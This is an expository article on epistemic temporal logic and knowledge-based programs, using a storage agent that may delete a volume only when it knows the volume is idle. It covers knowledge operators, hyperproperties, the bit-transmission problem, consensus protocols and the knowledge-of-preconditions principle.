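# Specifying when an agent may act by what it knows: epistemic temporal logic and knowledge-based specifications

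## When an agent may act: runs, information and knowledge

Epistemic temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing what agents know and how their knowledge changes over time. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on the information it has, whether a person, a robot or a process on a server. These languages combine epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, with temporal logic, which can express that something always holds or eventually happens. Computer scientists use them to analyse communication protocols, to check that a program keeps a secret, and to work out whether somebody watching a machine will ever notice a fault. They can also express exactly the everyday rule "do not do this unless you know that it is safe". A requirement that mentions what an agent knows is called a knowledge-based specification.

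Rules about what an agent must know before it acts are harder to specify than rules about outcomes. "Never delete a file that someone needs" concerns only what happens, but "Never delete a file unless you know that nobody needs it" also concerns which situations the agent could tell apart when it acted. An agent that deletes a file without knowing whether anyone needs it breaks the second rule, even if nobody does.

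### A volume and its monitor

Suppose a software agent manages disk storage. It may delete a storage volume (disk space that other programs can use) only if nobody is using it. The volume is either idle or in use, and its status never changes. Before any evidence comes in, the probability that it is idle is 0.8.

The agent cannot inspect the volume, but it has a monitor that checks once an hour and always stays silent when the volume is idle. The operator has installed either a reliable monitor, which reports at every check that the volume is in use, or a leaky one, which reports use with probability 0.9 at each check, independently of the other checks, and otherwise stays silent.

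Suppose the agent's policy is to delete the volume if the first check is silent and leave it alone otherwise. Three histories are conceivable.

| Volume | First check | Agent | Probability with the reliable monitor | Probability with the leaky monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | silence | deletes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| in use | report | leaves it alone | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| in use | silence | deletes | 0 | 0.02 |

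If the history in the top row occurs, the agent follows the rule "delete only if you know that the volume is idle" when the monitor is reliable, because silence then occurs only when the volume is idle. The agent breaks the rule when the monitor is leaky, because a volume in use could have produced the same silence. The events are identical in the two cases, so any formal account of the rule has to include what could have happened as well as what did.

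### Runs, states and traces

The usual model for this is the interpreted system, which *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi) and *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) define in nearly the same way. A global state describes everything relevant at one instant. It consists of a local state for each agent and a state for the environment, which covers everything else relevant, such as messages in transit or the true status of the volume. A run is a complete history that assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A system is the set of possible runs, and an interpreted system is a system together with a rule that determines which basic facts hold at each time in each run. A moment, written (r, t), is a run r together with a time t.

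The local state needs the most care. Moses's rule of thumb is that it should contain the information that the agent may use when it decides what to do. Depending on the application, that might be the whole contents of the agent's memory, the list of events it has observed, or the current state of a small automaton. For the storage agent, we use the list of monitor results so far. Keeping only the latest result would model a more forgetful agent, which may know less.

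The trace of a run records only the basic facts that hold at each time. The top row of the table shows a trace (idle, silence, deletion), which gives no information about whether the bottom row is possible.

### What it means to know

Two moments are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. The agent knows φ, written K φ, at a given moment if φ holds at every moment of every possible run that the agent cannot distinguish from the given one. In symbols, for an interpreted system I:

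The agent knows φ at a moment (r, t), written (I, r, t) ⊨ K φ, if and only if (I, r′, t′) ⊨ φ for every moment (r′, t′) where the agent has the same local state as at (r, t).

The sign ⊨ reads "satisfies", and with several agents each gets its own operator, K₁, K₂ and so on.

After one silent check by the reliable monitor, the volume is idle in every run consistent with the agent's record, so K idle holds. With the leaky monitor, the run in the bottom row of the table is also consistent with that record, so K idle fails. Even after n silent checks, there is a possible run in which the volume was in use and the monitor missed it n times. The chance of missing a volume in use n times is 0.1ⁿ, or one in ten billion after ten checks, but K does not depend on how unlikely a possible run is. The agent with a leaky monitor therefore never knows that a volume is idle. It can learn within an hour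 that a volume is in use, because an idle volume never sets off a report, so a single report gives K (in use).

Several laws follow from the definition because having the same local state sorts moments into groups.

- If K φ then φ. The present moment belongs to its own group, so φ has to hold here too. This is the usual dividing line between knowledge and belief, since beliefs can be false.
- If K φ then K K φ. At every other moment of the group, the moments to be checked are the very same ones, so K φ holds there as well.
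- If not K φ then K (not K φ), by the same argument. The agent with the leaky monitor knows that it does not know, and it could use that as a cue to hold back.
- If K φ and K (φ → ψ) then K ψ.
- If φ holds at every moment of every run, then K φ does too.

Logicians call this set of laws S5. Halpern and colleagues give it as a sound and complete system for reasoning about knowledge alone, which means that one can derive from it exactly those formulas that hold in every interpreted system. S5 does not include the converse of the first law, because the volume can be idle without the agent knowing it.

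Under the last two laws, an agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows. No actual reasoner does, but K measures information and leaves out computation. Moses gives the example of a bedside lamp whose switch, when off, "knows" that the lamp is not lit, because the lamp is never lit while the switch is off in any possible run. The switch computes nothing. An analyst ascribes the knowledge to it from outside, by looking at its local state and the set of runs. Halpern and Moses, whose work on networks of computers established this way of speaking, held in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that there is no single correct notion of what a processor knows, and that for some purposes one might prefer to count only facts stored explicitly in a designated part of its storage.

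### Knowledge is relative to the runs one takes as possible

When the lamp's switch is on, it knows that the lamp is lit only if the system contains no run with a burnt-out bulb. Moses makes the same point with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. Alice knows at time 2 that Bob has the message if messages always arrive in exactly one step, but not if the system also contains runs in which messages get lost or delayed. Her knowledge differs even though the run in which the message arrives belongs to both systems.

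A longer example of his shows how much this can matter. Four agents stand in a line, each with a number, and Agent 1 has to print the largest. Agent 1 has 75, and its neighbour, Agent 2, reports having 100, which is in fact the maximum. That single message is enough to let Agent 1 print 100 if the agents follow a protocol in which each passes down the line only the larger of its own number and the one it has received. If Agent 1 cannot rule out a fifth agent in the line, even all four numbers are not enough.

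In a third variant, Agent 1 has a clock. All agents start together, and each message takes one step. An agent forwards a number only if it is larger than every number that agent has sent before, and Agent 1 knows that no agent is more than three links away. When the message arrives at time 1, Agent 1 does not know the maximum. By time 3 it has received nothing more, so it knows the maximum, because in any run with a larger number another message would have arrived by then. Silence from the reliable monitor is informative for the same reason.

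Whether K idle holds depends on which runs the model includes. If the operator wrongly believes that the monitor is reliable and leaves the bottom row out of the set of runs, K idle holds in the model after one silent check, but the real agent will still occasionally delete a volume that is in use.

### Always, eventually, next, until

Permission to act is a matter of time as well as knowledge. Linear-time temporal logic, or LTL, provides four operators for statements about a single run. Read at time t:

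- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at time t + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later time, and φ holds at every time from now up to, but not necessarily including, that one.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later time.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later time.

Two of these would do, since F φ is "true U φ" and G φ is "not F not φ". Epistemic temporal logic adds K to them. The temporal operators move along one run, and K moves across to other runs. The two candidate rules for the storage agent then become

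- G (delete → idle), and
- G (delete → K idle).

The agent in the table breaks the second rule whenever it deletes with the leaky monitor. With that monitor, it could obey the rule only by never deleting.

Temporal and epistemic operators can nest, and their order matters. Before the first check, the agent with the reliable monitor does not know whether the volume is idle or in use, but it knows that it will know at the next step. Formally, K X (K idle or K (in use)) holds, while K idle and K (in use) both fail.

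Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses such nested formulas to require that whenever a hidden error occurs, an observer eventually knows that it has occurred. He tests this requirement on four small systems, in which the observer can see two signals, p and r, but not the error. In a run without an error, the observer sees p forever.

In the first system, p appears during the error and once more after it, and r appears from then on, so the observer finds out two steps late. In the second, p continues during and after the error, and the observer never finds out. In the third, p disappears at the instant of the error and then returns, and that one blank reading reveals the error if the observer keeps count of the steps. In the fourth, p may continue for any finite time after the error before r replaces it, so the observer is certain to find out, but there is no bound on when. The second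 system is like the leaky monitor with an idle volume, because no possible evidence distinguishes the actual case from the bad one.

### Why one trace cannot settle the matter

*A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a trace property as a set P of traces, and a system satisfies the property if all the system's traces lie in P. One can therefore check a system against P one trace at a time. The rule G (delete → idle) is a trace property, since a trace breaks it exactly when the trace contains the deletion of a volume in use. Every other formula built from basic facts using only temporal operators is also a trace property.

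By contrast, a trace alone does not always determine whether G (delete → K idle) holds. The trace (idle, silence, deletion) occurs with both monitors, but it meets the rule with the reliable one and breaks it with the leaky one.

A sceptic might reply that this proves less than it seems to. With the leaky monitor, the policy in the table also produces the bottom row, where the agent destroys a volume in use. The plain rule G (delete → idle) already condemns that system, so perhaps an ordinary check of single traces would catch every offender after all. The reply fails once we add a safeguard. Let the storage server refuse any request to delete a volume in use, and let the agent send such a request after every silent check. Three traces are now possible with the leaky monitor:

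a) idle, silence, deletion;

b) in use, report, no deletion;

c) in use, silence, no deletion (the server refused).

Suppose a system met the knowledge rule exactly when all its traces lay in some set P. The system with the reliable monitor has only the traces a and b and meets the rule, so a and b lie in P. A system with only b and c contains no deletions, so it meets the rule trivially, and c lies in P too. A system with all three traces would then have to meet the rule. It does not, because at the deletion in a the agent has seen exactly what it sees in c, where the volume is in use. So no such P exists, and the knowledge rule is not a trace property.

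The system with the safeguard never loses data. People who write such rules may still disagree about whether it is acceptable, because some care about the agent's grounds for deleting and others only about the result. The two rules differ here because the server helps determine whether a deletion takes place. Moses proves that if the agent's local state alone determines this, then in any system where every deletion is safe, the agent knows at every deletion that it is safe.

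A requirement on a whole set of traces is called a hyperproperty, a term Clarkson and Schneider coined in 2008. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) includes requirements about knowledge, information flow and robustness in this class because they "cannot be judged in terms of individual system executions". *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the simpler example of requiring a system to take the shortest path to its goal state. One trace is enough to show that the system reached that state, but judging whether it took the shortest path requires comparing that trace with the others that reach it.

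### Where the ideas come from

The definition of knowledge as truth in every possibility the knower cannot rule out comes from philosophy. Halpern and Moses link their definition to the possible-worlds approach in Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, with moments in runs as the worlds.

Artificial intelligence researchers became interested in knowledge through planning, an interest for which Moses cites a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. The standard example is a safe that an agent cannot open without knowing the combination. In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1977) combined a possible-worlds logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. In *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1985) concluded that a planning agent has to consider whether it has the information a plan requires, as well as whether the plan's physical prerequisites hold. In these problems, an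 agent that lacks the knowledge cannot perform the action. The storage agent, by contrast, can delete the volume at any time, and the question is whether it may do so.

That second sort of question was familiar to designers of distributed systems, in which separate computers cooperate by sending messages and each can act only on what it has locally. Halpern and Moses, who first presented their paper in 1984, noticed that these designers constantly argued in terms of knowledge, but that formal descriptions and proofs avoided the word. A designer would argue, for example, that once the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy, which is nearly the same as the storage agent's rule. Halpern and Moses gave "knows" an exact meaning in such arguments by identifying a system with the set of its possible runs. A formal logic of knowledge and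 time already existed; Halpern and colleagues credit the first propositional one to Sato, in 1977.

### Six ways to write the permission

The literature gives at least six answers to how a designer should write "delete only if it is safe" for an agent that cannot see whether deletion is safe. These answers first differ in the case of the leaky monitor.

- Put the test for knowledge into the agent's program, as van der Meyden, in *Knowledge-Based Programs*, does with a robot that halts if it knows that it is inside its goal region.
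- State only the safety condition, that no deletion ever hits a volume in use, and let the need for knowledge follow from it.
- Compare runs directly, and forbid a deletion if some other possible run gives the agent the same evidence with the volume in use.
- Set a probability threshold, and allow the deletion once the probability that the volume is idle, given the agent's local state, reaches a stated value.
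- Have the agent ask someone who can tell it the right action, or abstain and leave the volume alone, when the situation is unfamiliar.
- Judge the agent by what it knowingly did, so that destroying a used volume in ignorance and destroying it in full knowledge count as different acts.

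## Writing knowledge tests into the agent's program

The most direct way to give the storage agent its permission is to write it into the agent's program:

if K idle do delete

A knowledge-based program is one that may include tests of what the agent knows. Halpern and Fagin introduced such programs in 1989, and Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi worked out the theory, notably in their book *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). Designers already argue in terms of knowledge, and these programs let them write their rules in the same terms. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) gives a typical rule, which is to send an acknowledgement as soon as you know that the message has arrived. A designer who writes the rule this way can decide later how the agent comes to know, which depends on the network and on which of its parts can fail. Van der Meyden and Vardi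 expect such a design to be easier to modify when those circumstances change.

The storage program is slightly stricter than the rule G (delete → K idle), because it also requires the agent to delete the volume once it knows the volume is idle. An agent that never deletes anything obeys the rule but does not follow the program.

### How the tests get their meaning

In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, Halpern and Moses write a program as a list of clauses of the form "if K φ do a", where φ is a formula and a is an action. In every round, the agent picks a clause whose test holds and performs its action, or does nothing if no test holds. Every test begins with K because an agent's choice can depend only on its local state, and K φ has the same truth value whenever that state is the same. Ordinary tests are a special case, because a condition t is equivalent to K t if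 the local state alone determines whether t holds.

An agent can evaluate an ordinary test by looking at its own memory. Memory alone is not enough to evaluate K idle, because the answer depends on which other runs are possible. Those runs depend on what the agent does, which in turn depends on the answer. The standard semantics handles this circularity by guessing a system and checking the guess.

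1. Take a candidate interpreted system I.
2. Evaluate every test in I. This gives a list of allowed actions for each local state, which is an ordinary program. Call it Pg[I], where Pg is the knowledge-based program.
3. Let the agent follow Pg[I] in the given setting, which consists of the starting states, the behaviour of the environment and the effects of each action. Collect all the runs that can result.
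4. Accept I if these are exactly the runs of I.

In symbols, an ordinary program P implements Pg if P = Pg[I(P)], where I(P) is the system that P generates in the setting.

For the storage agent with the reliable monitor, let the candidate system contain two runs. In the first, the volume is idle, the checks are silent, and the agent deletes after the first check. In the second, the volume is in use, every check gives a report, and the agent leaves the volume alone. In this system K idle holds after silence and fails before the first check and after a report, so step 2 gives the ordinary program "delete after a silent check". Running that program produces the same two runs, so the candidate passes. With the leaky monitor, K idle never holds, and the same knowledge-based program gives "never delete". Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations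 with Synchronous Semantics*, accordingly describe a knowledge-based program as closer to a specification than to a program. Implementing one requires replacing each knowledge test with an equivalent condition on the agent's own variables.

The definition has an odd consequence for local states that never arise. With the reliable monitor, no run contains a report followed by silence, so no moment with that record exists to refute K idle. K idle therefore counts as true there, and the strict definition requires the agent to delete. Halpern and Moses also define a "de facto" implementation, which has to match the knowledge-based program only at local states that do arise, and they consider this enough for most purposes. But the other local states matter to a designer who is not quite sure of the monitor. If the monitor turns out to be leaky, the record "report, silence" will occur, and a strict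 implementation would then delete a volume that the monitor had reported in use an hour before.

### One implementation, several or none

The equation P = Pg[I(P)] may have one solution, several solutions or none. Let x be a variable that starts at 0 and that only the agent can change, and suppose that the agent keeps track of the time. Consider these two programs:

- self-fulfilling: set x to 1 if you know that x will eventually be 1;
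- self-defeating: set x to 1 if you do not know that x will eventually be 1.

Nothing here is left to chance, so a candidate system contains a single run, and the agent knows whatever is true in that run.

| Program | Candidate in which x stays 0 | Candidate in which x becomes 1 at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| self-fulfilling | The test fails, the agent does nothing and x stays 0. Accepted. | The test holds, the agent sets x to 1 at once. Accepted. |
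| self-defeating | The test holds, the agent sets x to 1. Rejected. | The test fails, the agent does nothing and x stays 0. Rejected. |

Neither program has an implementation in which x first becomes 1 at a later time. If x became 1 only at time 3, the agent would know this at time 0. The self-fulfilling program would then make it set x to 1 immediately, and the self-defeating program would stop it from ever setting x to 1. The self-fulfilling program therefore has exactly two implementations, and the self-defeating program has none.

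Realistic rules can have the same defect. Suppose the storage agent may delete a volume if it knows that nobody will use the volume again. Suppose also that somebody might use any existing volume at any time. If the agent's ordinary program deletes the volume immediately, then nobody will use it again, the agent knows this, and the rule allows the deletion. If its program never deletes the volume, then somebody may yet use it, and the rule forbids deletion. Both programs implement the rule, and the rule gives no grounds for choosing between them.

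### When there is exactly one

Fagin and colleagues found that such cases cannot arise if every test depends on the past, meaning that any two candidate systems that agree up to time t also agree on whether the test holds at time t. One can then build the implementation forwards without guessing. The starting states determine the tests at time 0, these tests determine the actions in the first round, the actions determine which states are possible at time 1, and so on. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) gives a version in which a program has at most one solution if and only if its tests depend on the past across all its solutions.

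This condition is awkward to check directly, but Huang and van der Meyden recall that it holds whenever the tests contain no temporal operators and the agents always know the time (the semantics is then called synchronous). An agent that knows the time can confuse the present only with other moments at the same time t, so the result of a test without temporal operators depends only on moments at t. The storage program meets both conditions, and its agent can tell the time by counting its hourly checks.

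Knowing the time is not enough if the test looks ahead, as both programs for x show. Avoiding the future is not enough if the agent has no clock. Knapp and colleagues take an agent that cannot see x and does not know the time, with x starting at 0, and give it one step in which to act:

- if you know that x is not 1, set x to 3;
- if you know that x is not 3, set x to 1.

If x can become 1 but not 3, the agent cannot rule out that x is already 1. Only the test about 3 then holds, so x can become 1 but not 3, as assumed. The same reasoning works with 1 and 3 swapped, so there are two solutions. A clock would remove the ambiguity, because at time 0 the agent would know that x is 0, both tests would hold, and it could choose either action.

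### A meaning for every program

One response to programs with no solution, or too many, is to change the semantics. *Knowledge-Based Asynchronous Programming* (de Haan, Hesselink and Renardel de Lavalette, 2003) requires a semantics to give a meaning to every program that can be written. Its procedure starts by treating all sequences of states as possible, so that agents know as little as they can. It evaluates the tests, generates the runs, evaluates the tests again in the new system, and so on. The sequence of systems must eventually repeat itself, and the procedure stops at the last system before a step would contradict something the agents already knew.

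Knapp and colleagues object that this procedure also gives a meaning to contradictory and self-fulfilling programs, so a designer gets no warning about them. For the blind agent above, it produces a system in which the agent does nothing. But an agent that did nothing would know that x is neither 1 nor 3, so both clauses would require it to act.

Their own proposal gives every program two bounds: the behaviour that must be possible and the behaviour that can be. A knowledge test definitely holds if φ is true in every indistinguishable state that can occur, and it definitely fails if φ is false in some indistinguishable state that must be reachable. Tightening one bound helps to tighten the other. Knapp and colleagues prove that the process only ever tightens the bounds and always reaches a stable end point. Take a blind agent with three clauses:

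- if you know that x is not 1, set x to 3;
- if you know that x is not 3, set x to 2;
- in any case, you may set x to 1.

| Pass | Values x must be able to take | Values x can take |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

The third clause makes 1 reachable, so the agent cannot know that x is not 1. This makes 3 unreachable. The agent therefore knows that x is not 3, which makes 2 reachable. When the bounds meet, as they do here, the program has exactly one solution. The bounds always meet for synchronous programs.

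For the ambiguous pair of clauses, the lower bound stays at 0 alone and the upper bound at 0, 1 and 3. The bounds can also stay apart for a program that has a unique solution, if that solution can be found only by trying out hypotheses. An example is the ambiguous pair with the added clause "if you know that x is neither 2 nor 3, set x to 2". The only solution lets x become 3, but the method does not find it. An undecided result is therefore a reason for the designer to look more closely, but it does not prove that the rule is defective.

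### The bit-transmission problem

The standard worked example has a sender S, a receiver R and a line that may lose any message in either direction. S holds one bit, 0 or 1, that R is to learn. An ordinary solution is for S to send the bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement, while R, once it has the bit, sends acknowledgements forever. A knowledge-based program for S is

if K_S K_R (bit) do nothing, otherwise send the bit,

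where K_R (bit) means that R knows which value the bit has. Halpern and Moses describe a run in which the bit is 0, the line loses the first message, and the next messages in each direction get through.

| Time | S has an acknowledgement | R has the bit | K_R (bit) | K_S K_R (bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

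The ordinary solution implements this program because, in the system that the solution generates, the test is true exactly when S has an acknowledgement. If S has an acknowledgement, then R sent it, and R sends one only after receiving the bit, so R knows the bit in every run that S cannot rule out. If S has no acknowledgement, there is a run in which the line has lost every message so far and S would see the same thing. R does not know the bit in that run, so the test is false. Replacing the test with a check for an acknowledgement therefore changes nothing.

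R's program can include a knowledge test too. In the version that Knapp and colleagues analyse, R sends an acknowledgement if it knows the bit and does not know that S knows R has it. R never stops acknowledging, because when messages from S stop arriving, R cannot tell whether S has received the acknowledgement or the line is losing messages.

Halpern and Moses then change how the line behaves and still give S a knowledge test, now K_S (R has received the bit). If messages always arrive in the round in which S sends them, S knows this after one round and stops without an acknowledgement. If messages always take exactly five rounds, S sends the bit ten times under the ordinary solution, because the acknowledgement takes another five rounds to come back, but only five times under the knowledge-based program. Halpern and Moses still think this wasteful, since a single message is certain to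 arrive and should be enough.

The obvious remedy, letting S stop as soon as it knows that R will *eventually* receive the bit, makes the program self-defeating again. If S sends, it knows that the bit will arrive and so should not send, but if it never sends, the bit never arrives and so it should send. Halpern and Moses report that this version was in a draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* for several months before they noticed the problem. Someone who writes "unless you know that the data will survive" into an agent's instructions can overlook the same problem.

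S should ask whether the bit would arrive even if S sent nothing now. The ordinary "if ... then" of logic cannot express this, because a conditional with a false first part is true. Whenever S sends, "if S sends nothing, the bit arrives" holds trivially, so by this test S should not have sent. Halpern and Moses instead use a counterfactual conditional, which they evaluate in the most similar situations in which S sends nothing. These situations lie outside the system that S's program generates, so Halpern and Moses include all runs that the setting allows and rank the program's own runs as the most likely. S then *believes* what holds in the most likely runs compatible with its local state. As long as everybody follows the program, this belief behaves like knowledge. With the five-round line, S sends one message. The designer has to specify which situations count as most similar, and Halpern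 and Moses found no guidance on that in the philosophical literature. They also mention an alternative by Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses, who weaken the semantics so that agents no longer automatically know their own program.

### What the method has delivered

Most of the successes come from distributed computing. Halpern and Zuck used knowledge-based programs for sequence transmission, in which the receiver R has to learn an ever longer string of bits. Bickford, Constable and colleagues (2011) recount in *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures* that Halpern and Zuck proved their programs correct and showed that many standard protocols are implementations of them, so one proof covers a whole family of protocols. In *A Knowledge Based Analysis of Cache Coherence*, Baukus and van der Meyden did something similar for cache coherence, which means keeping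 several processors' copies of the same data consistent. Their program relates each cache's actions to its knowledge about the other caches. Huang and van der Meyden list further analyses of atomic commitment, clock synchronisation, leader election and secure communication, and they built a tool that derives some implementations automatically.

The method can also find the best possible protocol. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) studies n agents that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one of their starting values. All agents that have not failed must decide in the same round. Up to t agents may crash, and a crashing agent sends only some of its last messages. Moses and Tuttle had shown that agents can decide on 0 simultaneously only if it is common knowledge among those still running that somebody started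 with 0, meaning that they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on. The knowledge-based program uses this requirement as a test. If an agent knows it is common knowledge that somebody started with 0, it decides 0. Otherwise, if it knows the same about 1, it decides 1. Otherwise, it waits.

The messages that agents exchange and the records they keep are a separate design choice. Dwork and Moses had already found the fastest protocol for agents that exchange everything they know, but this takes a lot of communication. Alpturer and colleagues prove that an implementation of the program that solves the problem decides, in every pattern of crashes, at least as early as any other correct protocol with the same exchange of information. The proof assumes that the exchange carries no information about the agents' decisions. The designer still has to work out, for each exchange,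 which condition on an agent's own variables is equivalent to common knowledge.

For three protocols from the literature this gave the following results.

- In FloodSet, agents pass on the set of starting values they have heard of. Its textbook version decides after t + 1 rounds. The earliest possible time is the smaller of t + 1 and n − 1, which saves a round if all agents but one may crash.
- In Counting FloodSet, agents also count missing messages. This helps only an agent that hears from nobody in some round, and remembering the counts from all earlier rounds brings no further gain.
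- In Vectorized FloodSet, agents also record who started with which value. Its published version waits for t + 1 rounds as well. With ten agents and at most four crashes that means five rounds, but if three agents crash before sending anything, the survivors can decide after three.

Alpturer and colleagues also designed a new exchange, SendWaste, in which agents count missing messages and send each other an estimate of how far the number of crashes has exceeded one per round. Agents using it decide at most one round later than they would with the protocol of Dwork and Moses, and the size of their messages does not grow with t. These results are theorems for one failure model, in which agents crash but never lie, and each needed a separate proof. Within those limits, they support the claim that asking what an agent must know can reveal room for improvement that designers had missed for years.

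### The objection that such programs are fragile

In 1991 Beverly Sanders raised the best-known difficulty. As de Haan and colleagues summarise it, strengthening a knowledge-based program's initial conditions can make it lose properties it had. In an ordinary program, excluding some starting states only removes runs, so whatever held in every run still holds in the rest. With knowledge tests, excluding starting states also gives the agent more knowledge, which can change its actions and so create new runs.

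Suppose the storage agent has the leaky monitor and the program "copy the volume to a second disk if you do not know that it is idle". The agent never knows that the volume is idle, so it always makes a copy. If we also assume that the operator hands out only idle volumes, the agent knows from the start that the volume is idle and never copies it. Adding the assumption therefore makes the property "a copy eventually exists" fail.

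*A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, written in reply to Sanders, presents this as a property that only seems counterintuitive. The copying example suggests why one might take that view. The designer asked for a copy in case of doubt, and the assumption removed the doubt. If the designer wanted a copy regardless, the program should not have mentioned knowledge. Van der Meyden and Vardi describe the same property favorably when they claim that such designs are easy to adapt. The sender's program for the lossy line also worked for the five-round line because its implementation changed with the line.

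This reply works as long as the new assumption is true. If an ordinary program copies every volume and its designers wrongly assume that all volumes are idle, the mistake may invalidate a proof, but the program still copies every volume. In a knowledge-based program, the assumption is used to derive what the agent does, so an agent built on the same mistake will fail to copy volumes that are in use.

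Ordinary programs without knowledge tests can have the same fragility. Bickford and colleagues give an example with two agents, 0 and 1, each with a private variable. Agent 0's program keeps its variable at 0, and agent 1's program keeps its variable at 1. Suppose the values are secret, so neither agent may know the other's value. Each program alone meets its half of this requirement because it doesn't restrict the other agent's variable. When the programs are combined, each variable has the same value in every possible run, so each agent knows the other's value and the requirement fails.

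Changing the assumptions about the system affects the storage program's permission to delete and its requirement to delete differently. Take a fixed ordinary program that deletes only when the agent knows that the volume is idle. At each deletion, the volume is idle in every run the agent cannot rule out. Adding an assumption that removes some runs leaves this true of the runs that remain, so the program still satisfies the permission. Discovering a new way for the monitor to fail adds runs, and the program may then delete when the agent doesn't know that the volume is idle. The requirement to delete as soon as the agent knows can instead fail when runs are removed. If a new assumption lets the agent know an hour earlier that the volume is idle, the old program deletes an hour too late.

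## Stating only the safety condition and deriving the need to know

A designer can also leave knowledge out of the specification and write only the rule G (delete → idle). To satisfy this rule in every run, an agent that acts on its own information must delete only when it knows that idle holds. This follows from what Moses calls the knowledge of preconditions principle, by which if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that the condition holds is also necessary.

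His example is a cash machine. The bank requires its machines to pay only customers whose balance is large enough. Alice has enough money, but the machine cannot reach the rest of the bank and turns her down. The bank's requirement does not mention what the machine knows. But if the machine paid her without any information about her balance, it would also pay in a possible run where its local state is the same and the customer has no money. To meet the requirement in every run, it has to refuse Alice.

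### The theorem and its proof

The exact statement needs two definitions, both relative to a fixed system.

- A fact φ is a *necessary condition* for agent i's action α if φ holds at every moment of every run at which i performs α.
- An action α is a *conscious action* for i if i's local state fully determines whether i performs it. In other words, at any two moments with the same local state, i performs α at both or at neither.

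*Knowledge and Distributed Coordination* (Moses, 2019) calls conscious actions deterministic, and "conscious" does not imply awareness here. If an agent follows a deterministic program and gets to move at every step, all its actions are conscious.

The theorem is that if α is a conscious action for i and φ is a necessary condition for α, then K_i φ is also a necessary condition for α.

1. Take any moment (r, t) at which i performs α, and any moment (r′, t′) at which i has the same local state.
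2. Since α is conscious, i performs α at (r′, t′) too.
3. Since φ is necessary for α, φ holds at (r′, t′).
4. This is true of every moment that i cannot distinguish from (r, t), so K_i φ holds at (r, t).

The proof does not depend on clocks, the shape of the network or how the agents communicate, so the theorem gives a property that all solutions to a problem share. In the example with four agents in a line, Moses compares the run in which 100 is the largest number with one in which Agent 3 has 150. If Agent 1 can receive the same report from Agent 2 in both runs, it may not print 100 in either, because 100 would be wrong in the second. Correct protocols differ in when Agent 1 learns the maximum, but in all of them it knows the maximum when it prints.

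### What this means for the storage agent

The converse of the theorem follows immediately, because whatever an agent knows is true. So for a conscious action, "act only if φ" holds throughout a system exactly when "act only if you know φ" does.

The designer can therefore reject the policy of deleting a volume after one silent check by the leaky monitor without mentioning knowledge. The designer only needs to find one run in which the agent deletes a volume in use.

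The rule is no more lenient without the knowledge operator. An agent that waits for ten silent checks before deleting a volume will delete one that is in use in about one run in fifty billion. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a run, but it is possible, so the plain rule forbids the policy.

The theorem's premise is just as strict, because the condition must hold in every run. Moses applies the principle to a legal system that jails only guilty people, and infers that the judge must know they are guilty. If a court sometimes jails an innocent person, guilt is not a necessary condition for jail in that system, and the theorem implies nothing about what its judges know. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) studies conditions that must hold only with high probability, for which the theorem fails as it stands.

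The equivalence also depends on which action the designer constrains. Suppose again that the storage server refuses to delete volumes in use, and that the agent sends a request after every silent check. The request is a conscious action, but the deletion is not, because it also depends on the server. The rule G (delete → idle) then holds even though the agent does not know that the volume is idle. The rule G (request → idle) fails, and an agent could satisfy it only by knowing that the volume is idle whenever it sends a request. A designer who wants the agent to act on knowledge can therefore get the effect of a knowledge rule by applying the plain rule to the action the agent controls.

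### Duties, and rules about ignorance

The theorem covers rules of the form "act only if". The same reasoning shows which other rules about knowledge a designer can replace with rules that don't mention it. The table applies when the action is conscious and the rule must hold throughout the system.

| Rule with "know" | Plain counterpart | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| act only if you know φ | act only if φ is true | equivalent |
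| act whenever you do not know φ | act whenever φ is false | equivalent |
| act whenever you know φ | act whenever φ is true | the plain rule is stricter |
| act only if you do not know φ | act only if φ is false | the plain rule is stricter |

A duty triggered by ignorance can be specified without the knowledge operator. Suppose that the agent copies the volume to a second disk whenever the volume is in use. If at some moment it doesn't know that the volume is idle, then there is a moment with the same local state at which the volume is in use. The agent copies the volume at that second moment, and because its local state is the same, it also does so at the first. It therefore copies the volume whenever it doesn't know that the volume is idle.

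A duty to act, however, may need to mention knowledge explicitly. An agent with the reliable monitor can follow the instruction "Delete the volume as soon as you know that it is idle" after the first check. It cannot follow "Delete the volume whenever it is idle", because before the first check its local state is the same whether the volume is idle or in use, so to obey in one case it would have to delete in both. Similarly, if a bank told its machines to pay every customer with enough money, a disconnected machine would have to pay everybody who asked.

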